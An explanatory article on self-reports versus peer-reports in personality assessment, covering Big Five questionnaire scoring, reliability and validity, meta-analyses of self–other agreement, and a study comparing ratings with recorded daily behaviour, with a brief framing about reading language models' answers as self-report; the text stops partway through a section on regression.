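# Self-report and peer-report in personality assessment, and the reading of language models' text as self-report

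## Two ways to measure personality: asking the person and asking others

Personality assessment measures fairly stable differences in how people think, feel and behave. Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as sociability directly, so they infer it, mostly from questionnaires. In a self-report, a person rates statements about himself or herself. In a peer-report, also called an informant-report, observer-report or other-report, someone else, such as a friend, relative or colleague, rates the person. The person being rated is called the target.

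Researchers now also face the choice between self-report and peer-report when they study language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) based their test on human self-report, so they did not have to decide who could count as a model's peer. Judging that choice requires knowing what self-reports and peer-reports measure in people, and how each can go wrong.

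### The Big Five and the scoring of a questionnaire

The Big Five are five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, and neuroticism or its opposite, emotional stability. Psychologists identified them by looking for descriptions that go together. People described as "hard-working" are often also described as "prepared" and seldom as "messy", so all three words indicate how conscientious someone is. Some of the early work used peer-report. Around 1960, the US Air Force researchers Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five such groups of descriptions in ratings of officers by their peers.

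A widely used questionnaire has fifty statements, ten for each trait, from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of statements for personality tests. The table gives two statements for each trait, with short trait descriptions adapted from Karra and colleagues.

| Trait | High scorers, against low scorers | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers the score |
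|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable and energetic, against reserved and solitary | Am the life of the party | Don't talk a lot |
| Agreeableness | Generous and modest, against unreliable and boastful | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
| Conscientiousness | Efficient and organized, against sloppy and careless | Am always prepared | Shirk my duties |
| Emotional stability | Secure and confident, against sensitive and nervous | Am relaxed most of the time | Get stressed out easily |
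| Openness (IPIP's name is "Intellect/Imagination") | Inventive and curious, against dogmatic and cautious | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Under IPIP's scoring rule, a statement from the third column adds its rating to the score, while a statement from the last column adds 6 minus its rating. Someone who rates "I don't talk a lot" a 4 therefore adds 6 − 4 = 2 to his or her extraversion score.

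Suppose a respondent rates the five direct extraversion statements 2, 4, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 15. The ratings of the five reversed statements are 4, 4, 2, 4 and 5, which become 2, 2, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 11. The extraversion score is then 26 on a scale from 10 to 50. Some researchers, including Karra and colleagues, divide by the number of statements and would report 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Neuroticism can be scored from the emotional stability statements, because IPIP treats the two as opposite ends of one dimension, or nearly so. An emotional stability score of 35 out of 50 corresponds to a neuroticism score of 60 − 35 = 25.

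Reversed statements also limit the error from a respondent who agrees with every statement, perhaps without reading the questionnaire. Fifty ratings of 5 produce an extraversion score of 30, the exact midpoint, because five statements count 5 and five count 1. The protection is weaker for traits with unequal numbers of direct and reversed statements. Emotional stability has two direct statements and eight reversed ones, so the same ratings give a score of 18, which could suggest a rather nervous person. Openness has seven direct and three reversed, so its score is 38, which could suggest an imaginative person.

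IPIP's compilers also recommend mixing statements about different traits, so that respondents pay attention to each one instead of repeating the same answer. They otherwise let researchers reorder, reword or translate the statements, because they believe slight changes in procedure have little effect on the results.

### One statement, two points of view

Turning a self-report into a peer-report usually takes only a change of grammar. "I don't talk a lot" becomes "She doesn't talk a lot", and the scale and scoring stay the same. In *The (In)significance of Executive Functions for the Trait of Self-Control*, researchers converted a fifty-statement questionnaire for use by colleagues and teachers. "I'm usually not late for meetings" was easy to put in the third person, but they had to drop ten statements that were too introspective for an outsider to answer.

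Self-reports and peer-reports measure different things, even when the items are worded the same. A self-report records how people see themselves, which Karra and colleagues describe as part of a person's identity. A peer-report records the impression the person makes on others, or reputation. The two can therefore differ even when everyone answers honestly and carefully. For example, a man who finds company a strain may have taught himself to chat with everyone at work. He may give "I don't talk a lot" a 4, thinking of his evenings and of what he would do if left alone, while his colleagues give it a 2.

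Some psychologists use "identity" and "reputation" more narrowly. In 2016 Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed the trait-reputation-identity model, which Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* described for general readers. The model separates the part of the ratings that the target and the informants share from the parts unique to each side. *What is the moral person like?*, by Pringle, Sun and Carlson, applied an extended version to moral character. It defines moral identity as only what is unique in a person's view of his or her own morality, and moral reputation as only what is unique in other people's view, so whatever both sides agree on belongs to neither. In the example of the talkative colleague, the shared part would be whatever tendency to talk shows up in both his answers and the informants'.

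Shchebetenko, in *Personality Reported*, urges more caution about what any such rating stands for, arguing that self-reports and informant-reports are also psychological products in their own right, which express how respondents construe themselves or others when faced with a particular task. This is a reason not to assume that the part the two kinds of report share is the real personality and the rest is error. On this view, an extraversion score of 2.6 primarily records how people described themselves or someone else, and it takes further evidence to show that the score also reflects how the person described behaves.

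### What each source knows, and how it errs

People know a great deal about themselves. The psychologist David Funder points out in *Personality Data*, a chapter of his W. W. Norton textbook, that a person is present in every situation of his or her own life, whereas even close acquaintances see one or a few of its settings. People also have access to their own thoughts, feelings and intentions. A colleague who looks calm all day may lie awake worrying, and only that colleague can take those nights into account when rating "I worry about things". For a few characteristics, such as self-esteem, the person's own view is decisive, because someone who thinks he or she has high self-esteem has it.

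The best-known error of self-report is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The flattering answer to an item such as "I insult people" is obvious. Funder writes that many people describe themselves as smarter, kinder, more honest or psychologically healthier than they are, and that narcissists do so especially strongly, though some people err in the other direction. Some of this flattery is deliberate and some is sincere, and a reader can't tell which from the answers alone. IPIP's instructions promise confidentiality and tell respondents to describe themselves as they are now, not as they wish to be. This may discourage deliberate flattery, but it can do little about a flattering self-image that the respondent believes.

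A bias that everyone shared equally would do little harm. If all respondents added half a point to their own agreeableness ratings, their order from least to most agreeable would not change, and most personality research depends on that order. But people flatter themselves by different amounts, so a high score can come from a kind person or a vain one.

Self-reports can also be wrong without being flattering. Funder compares people to fish that do not notice they are wet. Someone who has been grouchy every day for thirty years has little to compare it with. Other truths are painful to recognize, and some people have little interest in their own personality. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, also cite research in which people's access to their own mental states led them to construct false reasons for what they had done.

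Peers judge personality from the behaviour they have seen. A college roommate, for example, may have watched the target work, relax, deal with a partner and open a rejection letter. Peers can also take context into account without being told to. They will not read much into someone crying over a friend's death, but may well do so if the cause was a cancelled game of Frisbee. Peers are the right people to ask about charm, which exists only in others' reactions, just as the target is the right person to ask about self-esteem. Reputation also has practical consequences, since an employer who thinks a candidate is conscientious is more likely to offer the job.

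But people behave somewhat differently at home, at work and among friends, and a peer who knows someone from one setting may never have seen them in the others. Peers also have little access to a person's thoughts and feelings. They remember extreme or upsetting episodes most easily, although Funder holds that mundane, everyday behaviour is usually more informative about personality. Prejudice can also bias their ratings.

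In Funder's own studies, students name the two people on campus who know them best, and the researchers invite those two to the laboratory. This provides well-acquainted raters, but it also lets students choose people who like them. Psychologists call the result the letter of recommendation effect, because students tend not to ask for references from professors who think poorly of them. Peer-reports are therefore not a neutral check on self-flattery, and when students pick their own raters, the peer-reports may be as favourable as the self-reports.

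### Why researchers mostly ask the person

For a self-report, a researcher needs a willing participant and a questionnaire. A peer-report also requires the names of suitable acquaintances, a way to reach them, and their agreement to take part. Funder thinks self-report is the most widely used kind of personality data mainly because it takes fewer resources to collect, and that researchers probably overuse it.

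Vazire and Mehl, citing Vazire's earlier tally, report that 70% of the studies involving personality assessment in the 2003 volume of the *Journal of Research in Personality* relied on self-report alone. The figure covers one journal in one year, more than two decades ago, so it may not represent the field today. Vazire and Mehl suspect that researchers relied on self-report because they believed in it, as well as because of cost. They quote an anonymous reviewer who held that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings", and they went on to test that belief against recordings of daily life.

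### Correlation, reliability and validity

To compare two sets of ratings, psychologists normally compute a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. They first express each score as a distance from the group's average, in units of the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). Then they multiply each target's two values together and average the products:

r = average of (self-rating in standard units × peer-rating in standard units)

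Targets who are above average on both ratings, or below average on both, raise the correlation, while those who are above average on one and below average on the other lower it. At +1, the paired ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, a straight-line rule based on one set of ratings doesn't help predict the other.

Self–other agreement is a correlation of this kind, computed across many targets. Differences in level don't affect it, so friends could rate every target a full point more extraverted than the targets rate themselves and the correlation could still be +1. It can't be computed for a single target, because one pair of scores has no order to compare.

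A reliable questionnaire is consistent, meaning that it gives nearly the same result when the same people fill it in again, provided the trait has not changed. OpenTextBC's *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes university students who took a self-esteem questionnaire twice, a week apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at +.95, and by convention +.80 or more counts as good.

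Consistency across the statements within one questionnaire has its own measure, Cronbach's alpha. For n statements whose average correlation with one another is p, a standard formula is

α = np / [1 + p(n − 1)]

IPIP's ten extraversion statements have an average intercorrelation of .40, which gives an alpha of 4 / 4.6, or .87. That is the highest alpha of the five scales; conscientiousness has the lowest, at .79. Interrater reliability, or how closely two raters of the same targets agree, also matters for peer-reports.

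The formula also implies that adding statements of equal quality makes a scale more reliable. Funder illustrates this in *Quality of Data* (W. W. Norton) with a school exercise. Pupils measured the distance to another school by laying a metre-long stick end over end, and their results ran from about 750 metres to over 1,200. Yet the averages of three classes of 35 were 957, 959 and 956 metres, because the random mistakes had nearly cancelled out. Averaging the ratings of several friends works in the same way. This gives peer-report an advantage, because many friends can rate the same target, but only the target can provide a self-report. Averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone shares, however. If all the sticks had been five centimetres short, the three classes would have agreed just as well on a wrong distance. Similarly, three raters who are all fond of the target can agree on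 a rating that is too favourable.

Psychologists therefore also need the idea of validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The open textbook gives the example of a researcher who measures self-esteem by the length of people's index fingers. The measurements would be almost the same every week but would have nothing to do with self-esteem. Personality has no true value to look up, so psychologists gather evidence of validity indirectly. To check a sociability questionnaire, in Funder's example, they might ask acquaintances how sociable each person is and count the person's parties and social media posts in a week. If all these measures identify the same people as sociable, each gains some credibility. Peer-reports thus serve both as an alternative to self-reports and as part of the evidence on whether self-reports can be trusted.

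### Language models, before and after they become assistants

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, or weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn one into an assistant. In the first phase, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation, and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. A model that has only been pre-trained is a base model, which Karra and colleagues call a "foundation model". Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies.

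Given the questionnaire statement "I don't talk a lot", a base model produces a plausible continuation, such as the next line of a diary, a speech by a character in a novel or another item from a personality test. An instruction-tuned model usually treats the same words as a user's message and replies as the assistant. Marks and colleagues regard that assistant as a character whose lines the model predicts, and they warn against confusing the character with the model.

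## How closely self-ratings and other people's ratings agree

For decades, psychologists have compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by relatives, friends, colleagues and strangers. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combines this work in three meta-analyses that together cover 44,178 targets (the people being rated) in 263 samples. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives larger samples more weight, so one unusual group has little influence on the result.

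Each meta-analysis tested a different sign of accuracy. The first measured whether two people who rate the same target agree (interrater reliability). The second compared their ratings with the target's own (self–other agreement), and the third measured whether ratings predict first impressions, school grades and job performance. Connelly and Ones wanted all three because any one alone can mislead. Two raters may agree, for instance, because they hold the same stereotype about people with loud voices.

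### How a rater comes to judge a trait

To explain why some ratings are more accurate than others, Connelly and Ones use the realistic accuracy model, which David Funder proposed in 1995. In this model, a rater judges a trait correctly only if four things happen:

1. Relevance: the target does something that reflects the trait. A lost passport is likely to bring out a nervous person's nervousness, while a quiet film may not.
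2. Availability: the rater is in a position to perceive it. A friend who is travelling with the target can see the reaction, but a colleague back at the office can't.
3. Detection: the rater notices it. The friend may be looking at a phone.
4. Utilization: the rater interprets it correctly. The friend may see the target's hands shaking and blame the coffee.

Relevance and availability depend on the target and the surroundings, while detection and utilization depend on the rater. Accurate judgment requires all four steps, so even an attentive friend can't judge a trait that the target never shows.

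Funder also listed four things that make accurate judgement easier: a good judge, a good target, a good trait and good information. Connelly and Ones focused on traits and information because researchers have had trouble measuring who judges well or is easy to judge.

A trait should be easier to judge if it is high in observability, meaning that it shows clearly in behaviour, and low in evaluativeness, meaning that people don't see it as especially good or bad to have. Extraversion shows in how much people talk and whom they approach, whereas emotional stability and openness consist largely of feelings and thoughts. Agreeableness is highly evaluative, and Funder expected people to hide their disagreeable side, which would leave raters with fewer genuine cues. Good information mostly means knowing the target well, though spouses, parents and colleagues can know the same person well in different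 ways.

### Agreement with a single rater

The table gives the correlations that Connelly and Ones found between self-ratings and the ratings of one other person.

| Trait | All raters | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .51 | .61 | .51 | .30 | .27 |
| Conscientiousness | .50 | .57 | .51 | .24 | .18 |
| Openness | .45 | .57 | .50 | .27 | .16 |
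| Emotional stability | .43 | .54 | .42 | .18 | .10 |
| Agreeableness | .39 | .50 | .39 | .31 | .12 |

These figures include a correction for retest error, because small changes in people's answers from one week to the next pull correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of the other person's ratings)

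Before the correction, the averages for all raters ran from .29 for agreeableness to .41 for extraversion.

If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of .51 means that about two in three people who rate themselves as more extraverted than average also get an above-average rating from the other person. By chance, half would. For emotional stability as rated by strangers, the correlation is .10 and the proportion is about 53 in 100.

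Agreement varies more between types of rater than between traits. Family members agree with targets at .50 to .61 and strangers at .10 to .27. Time spent together doesn't explain the gap well, because colleagues see each other for much of the working week but do only a little better than strangers on most traits. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than frequent contact. People are unlikely to tell colleagues about self-doubt or a passion for poetry, so colleagues miss many cues to emotional stability and openness.

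Their comparison of people who share a home supports this. Agreement with targets about openness was .60 for roommates and .15 for people who merely lived in the same house or dormitory. For conscientiousness it was .59 and .32. Roommates are often friends already, which could explain the difference, but Connelly and Ones cite a study by Kurtz and Sherker of roommates who hadn't known each other before. After two weeks, their agreement on most traits was about as low as that of colleagues. By week 15 it had risen to the level of friends or family, and it didn't depend on how good the relationship was.

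Parents have usually known the person being rated longer than anyone else, but their ratings agree less with self-ratings than spouses' ratings do. For extraversion, agreement is .45 for parents and .63 for spouses. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may see their children too favourably, or may still describe them as they were when they were younger. Parents also seldom see their children among friends, where extraversion shows most.

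The order of the traits in the table roughly fits Funder's two properties. Extraversion, the most observable trait, comes first, and agreeableness, the most evaluative, comes last. But Connelly and Ones doubt that agreeableness is hard to rate because people hide their bad behaviour. If people did, even a large group of relatives would lack the evidence to rate it well, but a calculation described below suggests that such a group would agree with the target very well. The difficulty seems to come from individual raters, whose ratings of a target's agreeableness may depend on how much they like the target, which varies from one rater to the next.

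### When the raters disagree with each other

People who rate the same person's personality agree only modestly. In the first meta-analysis, the average correlation between two raters was .43 for extraversion and between .32 and .36 for the other four traits. Correcting for retest error raises these figures to between .39 and .51. For comparison, Connelly and Ones report that two people's ratings of someone's abilities or job performance usually correlate at .52 to .85.

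Strangers are an exception to the rule that intimacy increases agreement. Two strangers agreed with each other about a target's extraversion at .48, after correction, whereas two people who lived with the target agreed at only .34. The strangers had usually watched the same short scene, such as a video of an interview, so they were judging the same behaviour and could rely on the same stereotypes. But strangers agreed with the target's self-rating at only .27. For openness, they agreed with each other at .37 and with the target at .16. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially when they have all seen the same small sample of behaviour.

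Where raters differ for reasons of their own, averaging helps. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from r, the correlation between two single raters:

reliability of k raters = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the formula for Cronbach's alpha again, with raters in place of statements. Agreement is highest, at about .45, when friends and relatives rate extraversion. With five such raters, reliability is 5 × .45 / (1 + 4 × .45) = 2.25 / 2.8, or .80, which just passes the conventional standard for good reliability. With four, it is .77. If agreement is .30, a more typical value, nine raters fall just short at .79, and ten reach 3 / 3.7, or .81.

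Few researchers can find ten acquaintances willing to rate each person, and with fewer raters, traits appear less strongly related to outcomes than they are. Connelly and Ones give the example of an outcome whose true correlation with extraversion is .50. Ratings of extraversion from one friend would correlate with the outcome at .34, from two friends at .40 and from five friends at .45.

Researchers can use the same logic to estimate self–other agreement with an unlimited number of raters. In the second meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones corrected self–other agreement again, this time using the correlation between raters instead of each rater's consistency over time. For friends' ratings of extraversion, the observed self–other correlation is .40, and two friends' ratings correlate at .46. Dividing .40 by the square root of .46 gives .59, and also correcting the self-ratings for retest error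 raises the estimate to .70. Across all kinds of raters, the corrected correlations are .82 for conscientiousness, .79 for openness, .77 for extraversion, .72 for emotional stability and .71 for agreeableness, much higher than the single-rater figures.

Removing whatever is peculiar to one rater raises agreement from .39–.51 to .71–.82. In Funder's terms, the higher figures estimate what agreement would be if raters detected every available cue and used it correctly. These figures are also similar across the five traits, so Connelly and Ones infer that traits differ in accuracy mainly because raters find some cues harder to notice and interpret. For agreeableness, agreement with family members' ratings rises from .50 with one rater to .91 with unlimited raters, which led Connelly and Ones to attribute the lower single-rater figure to raters' differing tastes.

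These higher figures are extrapolations, though, and some look too high. For openness as rated by people who share the target's home, the estimate is .99, which would make self-ratings and others' ratings practically identical. The likely reason is that the figure for agreement among raters came mostly from housemates and dormitory neighbours, who know the target slightly and agree with each other poorly, while the self–other correlations came mostly from roommates. Dividing a roommate's correlation by a housemate's reliability overcorrects. The overall figures of .71 to .82 draw on far more samples and are less affected by this problem, but studies with one or two raters are unlikely to reach them.

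Even at a correlation of .82, a good deal of disagreement remains. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one set of ratings that can be predicted linearly from the other, and the square of .82 is about two thirds. With a single rater, where the correlation is .51 or below, the share is about a quarter at most. Self-ratings and others' ratings clearly pick up something in common, since they would not agree this much if traits existed only in the minds of the raters. But they are not interchangeable, because they will often rank the same people differently.

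Some of the disagreement may have little to do with self-knowledge. Connelly and Ones describe a study by McCrae and colleagues, who interviewed couples about statements where a spouse's rating differed from the self-rating. Most often the two had understood the statement differently or had been thinking of different incidents. They almost never attributed the difference to deliberate faking. The interviews can't rule out unconscious flattery, and they involved only spouses, who know each other unusually well.

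### Newer and larger samples

Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, added an optional informant form to an existing online personality survey and received 1,554 reports on 921 targets. Agreement was .63 to .72 for four of the Big Five traits and .42 for openness. Most of these figures are well above Connelly and Ones's averages for a single rater, but the sample was highly self-selected. Of the more than 158,000 people who completed the self-report, fewer than one in 150 had a report from someone else. People who recruit an informant may have closer relationships or be more confident about what the informant will say.

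In the largest recent study, *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) invited members of Estonia's national biobank to describe themselves on 198 statements and to name someone who would describe them on the same list. They obtained usable pairs of reports for 20,886 people, and 56% of the informants were partners or spouses. People who provided an informant were somewhat more open and more satisfied with life than those who didn't, but their personalities were otherwise very similar.

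On the 136 individual personality statements that the researchers kept, self- and informant-ratings correlated at between .15 and .64, with a median of .30. These correlations are low partly because a single statement is a crude measure. For three statements about life satisfaction, such as "Am happy with my life", the correlations were .42, .37 and .36 separately, and .48 when the statements were combined into one score. So a partner or friend can partly see how satisfied someone is with their life, even though that feeling is private.

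Mõttus and colleagues used the overlap between the two reports to solve a problem that affects most personality research. When the same person rates both traits and life satisfaction, a habit of giving cheerful answers can push up both ratings and create a correlation that isn't real. If the researcher takes the traits from one person and the satisfaction from another, the habit can't do this, but the correlation is then too low, because the two raters agree imperfectly. The researchers' remedy is to compute the correlation across raters in both directions and divide out the disagreement:

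r(true) = √[(r of self-rated x with informant-rated y × r of informant-rated x with self-rated y) / (self–informant agreement on x × self–informant agreement on y)]

If self-ratings of each characteristic correlate at .20 with informant ratings of the other, and self and informant agree at .40 on each characteristic, the estimate is √(.04 / .16), or .50. As a check, the researchers applied the method to pairs of statements with nearly the same meaning, which should give estimates close to 1. The estimate for "Keep my promises" and "Break my promises" was .97, ignoring the minus sign. The researchers then found that personality traits predicted life satisfaction with an accuracy of about .80 to .90, far better than earlier single-rater studies had suggested.

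The method assumes that the two raters don't share biases. That may not quite hold for couples, who have often discussed each other's characters for years and may have come to share the same mistaken view. Still, the Estonian study shows that researchers can use two imperfect reports without deciding which one is right.

### Whether people rate themselves more favourably

A high correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings doesn't rule out self-flattery, because correlations ignore differences in average level. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019), a meta-analysis of 33,033 people in 152 samples, compared the average self-rating with the average informant-rating of the same people. The average difference was only about 0.04 standard deviations. It should have been much larger if people generally saw themselves more favorably than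 others see them.

A moderate gap between self-ratings and other people's ratings appeared only when the raters were strangers. Kim and colleagues think this is because people are critical of those they don't know, which would mean the bias is in the strangers' ratings.

The result weakens the common belief that self-reports are useless because everyone boasts. Self-reports may still be flattering, though, because the letter of recommendation effect may have made the informants' ratings just as favourable. An average difference near zero can also hide large individual differences, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low, and those differences matter at work.

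### Predicting grades and job performance

If self-ratings and others' ratings were interchangeable, they would predict outcomes equally well. In their third meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones compared how well the two predict academic achievement (mostly grades) and job performance. For self-ratings, they relied on earlier meta-analyses by other researchers. Two of these covered academic achievement and reached different results, so the table shows both.

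| Trait | Achievement, from one other person's rating | Achievement, from self-ratings | Job performance, from one other person's rating | Job performance, from self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .41 | .25 and .18 | .29 | .20 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .22 and .00 | .17 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .35 | .08 and −.02 | .11 | .11 |
| Openness | .18 | .14 and .08 | .22 | .04 |
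| Agreeableness | .01 | .01 and .05 | .17 | .11 |

The figures are corrected for error in the grades and performance measures but not in the personality ratings, so they compare one rating by another person with one rating by the target. The other person's rating predicted better in most cases, and clearly so for conscientiousness. Adding a self-rating to it improved prediction very little. For conscientiousness and job performance, the combined correlation was .31, against .29 for the other person's rating alone.

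Connelly and Ones estimate that conscientiousness, as rated by an unlimited number of other people, would correlate .55 with job performance. General mental ability, typically the best single predictor, reaches about .50. But for job performance they had only six or seven samples of others' ratings, with about 1,200 people at most, while the self-rating figures rest on well over a hundred samples for each trait. They were also comparing different groups of people in different studies. The correlation between extraversion and academic achievement is especially uncertain. It was high when principals, interviewers or people giving references did the rating, and low or even negative when friends and classmates did, possibly because students who are lively in front of a principal are ambitious more than sociable.

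Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) reached much the same conclusion about job performance in a separate meta-analysis, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*. All five traits predicted performance when observers rated them. Adding observers' ratings to self-ratings improved the predictions, but adding self-ratings to observers' ratings made no meaningful difference. According to a University of Iowa news release (2013), the team analysed 15 earlier studies and found observers' ratings about twice as predictive as self-ratings. The two meta-analyses appeared within about a year of each other and drew on a small literature, so they probably share some data and shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

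The raters in these job studies were mostly colleagues, who see the target at work. They may have no special insight into personality, only a better view of how the person behaves where performance is measured. Self-ratings also draw on the rest of the target's life.

Connelly and Hülsheger tested this in *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* (2012). They collected ratings of 97 targets from 291 raters, some of whom knew the target only outside work. These personal acquaintances kept the advantage over self-ratings, which they should have lost if the objection were right. When Connelly and Hülsheger combined their data with earlier meta-analyses, they also found that, except for openness, what only colleagues saw in a target added nothing to the impression that all kinds of raters shared. Connelly said in the University of Toronto's announcement, *Want better employees?* (2012),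 that observers "have a less clouded view of a person".

The study also found that people who overestimated their agreeableness and conscientiousness performed worse at work than people who didn't. Connelly compared them to Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, who has little idea why his staff don't enjoy working for him. Kim and colleagues found almost no self-flattery on average, but it can still make self-ratings worse at predicting job performance, because people who flatter themselves rank too high on traits employers want.

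With only 97 targets, however, an observed correlation of .25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .05 to .43. The result is good evidence that raters don't need to see the target at work, but it is too imprecise to show how large the acquaintances' advantage is.

Explanations other than a clearer view are also possible. In the third meta-analysis, self-ratings predicted the first impressions that targets made on strangers about as well as other people's ratings did. For extraversion, the correlations were .33 for self-ratings and .31 for ratings by one other person. If flattery badly distorted self-reports, they should have predicted less well here too, so Connelly and Ones doubt that bias is the full explanation.

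Another possibility is that observers' personality ratings and the measures of job performance both reflect reputation. These studies often used a supervisor's rating to measure performance, and people who make a good impression on their friends may also make one on their supervisors, regardless of how well they work. Connelly and Ones excluded cases in which the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance, but different raters can still share an impression of someone.

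*An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* (Wihler, Blickle and colleagues, 2022) summarizes evidence that makes this worry hard to dismiss. Hoffman and colleagues found that the peculiarities of individual raters accounted for 62% of the variation in job performance ratings. Connelly and colleagues later applied the trait-reputation-identity model, which separates what self and observers agree on from what only one side sees. They tested 20 links between personality and outcomes, mostly kinds of job performance. The part that self and observers agreed on was related to the outcome in four of these, while the part that only observers shared was related to it in 13.

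Wihler and colleagues suspected that these outcomes had been too general to match the traits. They studied 571 employees, who rated themselves and were each rated by two coworkers, and paired each trait with a kind of performance it should affect. Conscientiousness, for example, was paired with job dedication, which covers hard work, following rules and taking initiative. They also separated the performance ratings into a part that everyone agreed on and parts that only the employee or only the coworkers saw. For all five traits, the agreed part of personality now predicted the agreed part of performance. So the overlap between self-ratings and others' ratings carries information about how people work, and the observers' advantage in earlier studies probably came partly from judging people more accurately and partly from shared reputation.

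Self-ratings can predict some outcomes better than others' ratings do. Connelly and Ones cite two studies in which this was true of people's daily logs of their emotions. This fits the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, in which people know some of their own traits better than others do and know other traits less well. But emotion logs are themselves a kind of self-report, just as a supervisor's opinion is a kind of peer-report, so a fairer comparison needs a record of behaviour that comes from neither source.

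## Who predicts daily behaviour better, the person or close friends and family

Psychologists check ratings against a measure called the criterion. A criterion that comes from the person being rated favours self-ratings, because the same mistake can appear in both. For example, a student who thinks he is peaceable will probably leave a few quarrels out of his diary, and a friend who remembers them will then look inaccurate.

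In the earlier research that Vazire and Mehl describe, people predicted their own behaviour better than acquaintances did when they also reported the outcome, but other people did at least as well when psychologists observed the behaviour in a laboratory. Shrauger and colleagues asked people and their close acquaintances to predict events in the person's life, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later they asked the person what had happened, and the person's own predictions proved more accurate. In the laboratory, Kolar, Funder and Colvin found that acquaintances' ratings correlated with observed behaviour at .44 on average, against .28 for self-ratings. In a study by Levesque and Kenny, strangers who had met the target only briefly predicted extraverted behaviour with a correlation of .65, against .39 for the targets themselves.

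Laboratory behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's questionnaire answers, but it may not be typical. A quiet person may talk more because a psychologist is watching. Medical and other life outcomes are also independent of the ratings, but they have many causes. Smith and colleagues, for instance, found that coronary artery calcification was related to a spouse's rating of a person's hostility but not to the person's own rating. The spouses may have been the better judges, but calcification alone is not an adequate measure of hostility. Vazire and Mehl wanted a criterion that was independent of the ratings and representative of ordinary life.

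### What people expect

They first asked what people believe. In Study 1, 61 residents of Austin, Texas, rated 25 everyday behaviours, such as watching television, crying and talking on the phone, on a seven-point scale for how accurately people can predict how much they do each one themselves, and how accurately they can predict how much someone they know well does it.

The average rating was higher for the self on all 25 behaviours. The difference was negligible only for laughing (5.15 against 5.11) and largest for spending time alone (5.80 against 3.43). It averaged about one standard deviation across all the behaviours, which is very large for psychology. The respondents were friends, classmates and relatives of the research assistants, so they may have had more faith in self-insight than most people do.

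### Four days of recorded sound

In Study 2, Vazire and Mehl tested that belief on 80 undergraduates, most of them 18 years old. The students rated how much they did each of the 25 things compared with the average person, from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more"). They also named three people who knew them well, if possible their closest friend, a parent and a romantic partner. Vazire and Mehl asked these informants the same questions about the student online. About three quarters replied, giving 182 ratings, including 87 from friends, 55 from parents and 21 from romantic partners.

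The measure of daily behaviour came from the electronically activated recorder, a small audio recorder that the students carried from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when. The average student produced about 300 usable recordings from waking hours, or two and a half hours of sound. Ten research assistants noted what they could hear in each recording, such as a television, laughter or a lecture. A student's score for a behaviour was the percentage of recordings in which it occurred.

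The students seem to have behaved fairly normally. They mentioned the recorder in fewer than 3% of their recorded conversations, and when Vazire and Mehl let them erase anything they wanted, they erased almost nothing. The assistants couldn't agree on when someone was reading, and the students took the recorder off to sleep or play sport, so Vazire and Mehl dropped these behaviours. They also dropped eating and merged time alone with time spent with others, which left 20 behaviours to compare.

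They measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the recorded behaviour. The table gives the results for seven of the behaviours and the average for all 20. The column for one friend covers the 65 students who had a rating from a friend.

| Behaviour | Self | Informants combined | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 | .36 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 | .26 |
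| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 | .32 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 | .09 |
| Spending time with other people | .14 | .36 | .30 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 | .26 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 | .22 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 | .23 |

On average, the students and their informants were equally accurate. One friend did nearly as well as the combined informants, so this result doesn't depend on averaging several people's ratings. Neither source was very accurate, though. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .26 means that only about 58 in 100 people with an above-average rating for a behaviour also do it more than average. Some of the error must come from the measure of behaviour, because four days is a short sample.

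On some behaviours, one group was much more accurate than the other. The students were significantly more accurate than their informants about arguing, and the informants were significantly more accurate about attending class and talking one-on-one. These results need caution because, with 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one difference should be significant by chance. The result for arguing may also be unreliable because the recorder picked up arguments in only 0.2% of clips, less than one clip for the average student.

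### Whether the two sources add to each other

Two equally accurate sources could be telling researchers the same thing. To find out, Vazire and Mehl used regression, which predicts the behaviour from both ratings at once:

predicted behaviour = β₁ × self-rating + β₂ × informants' rating

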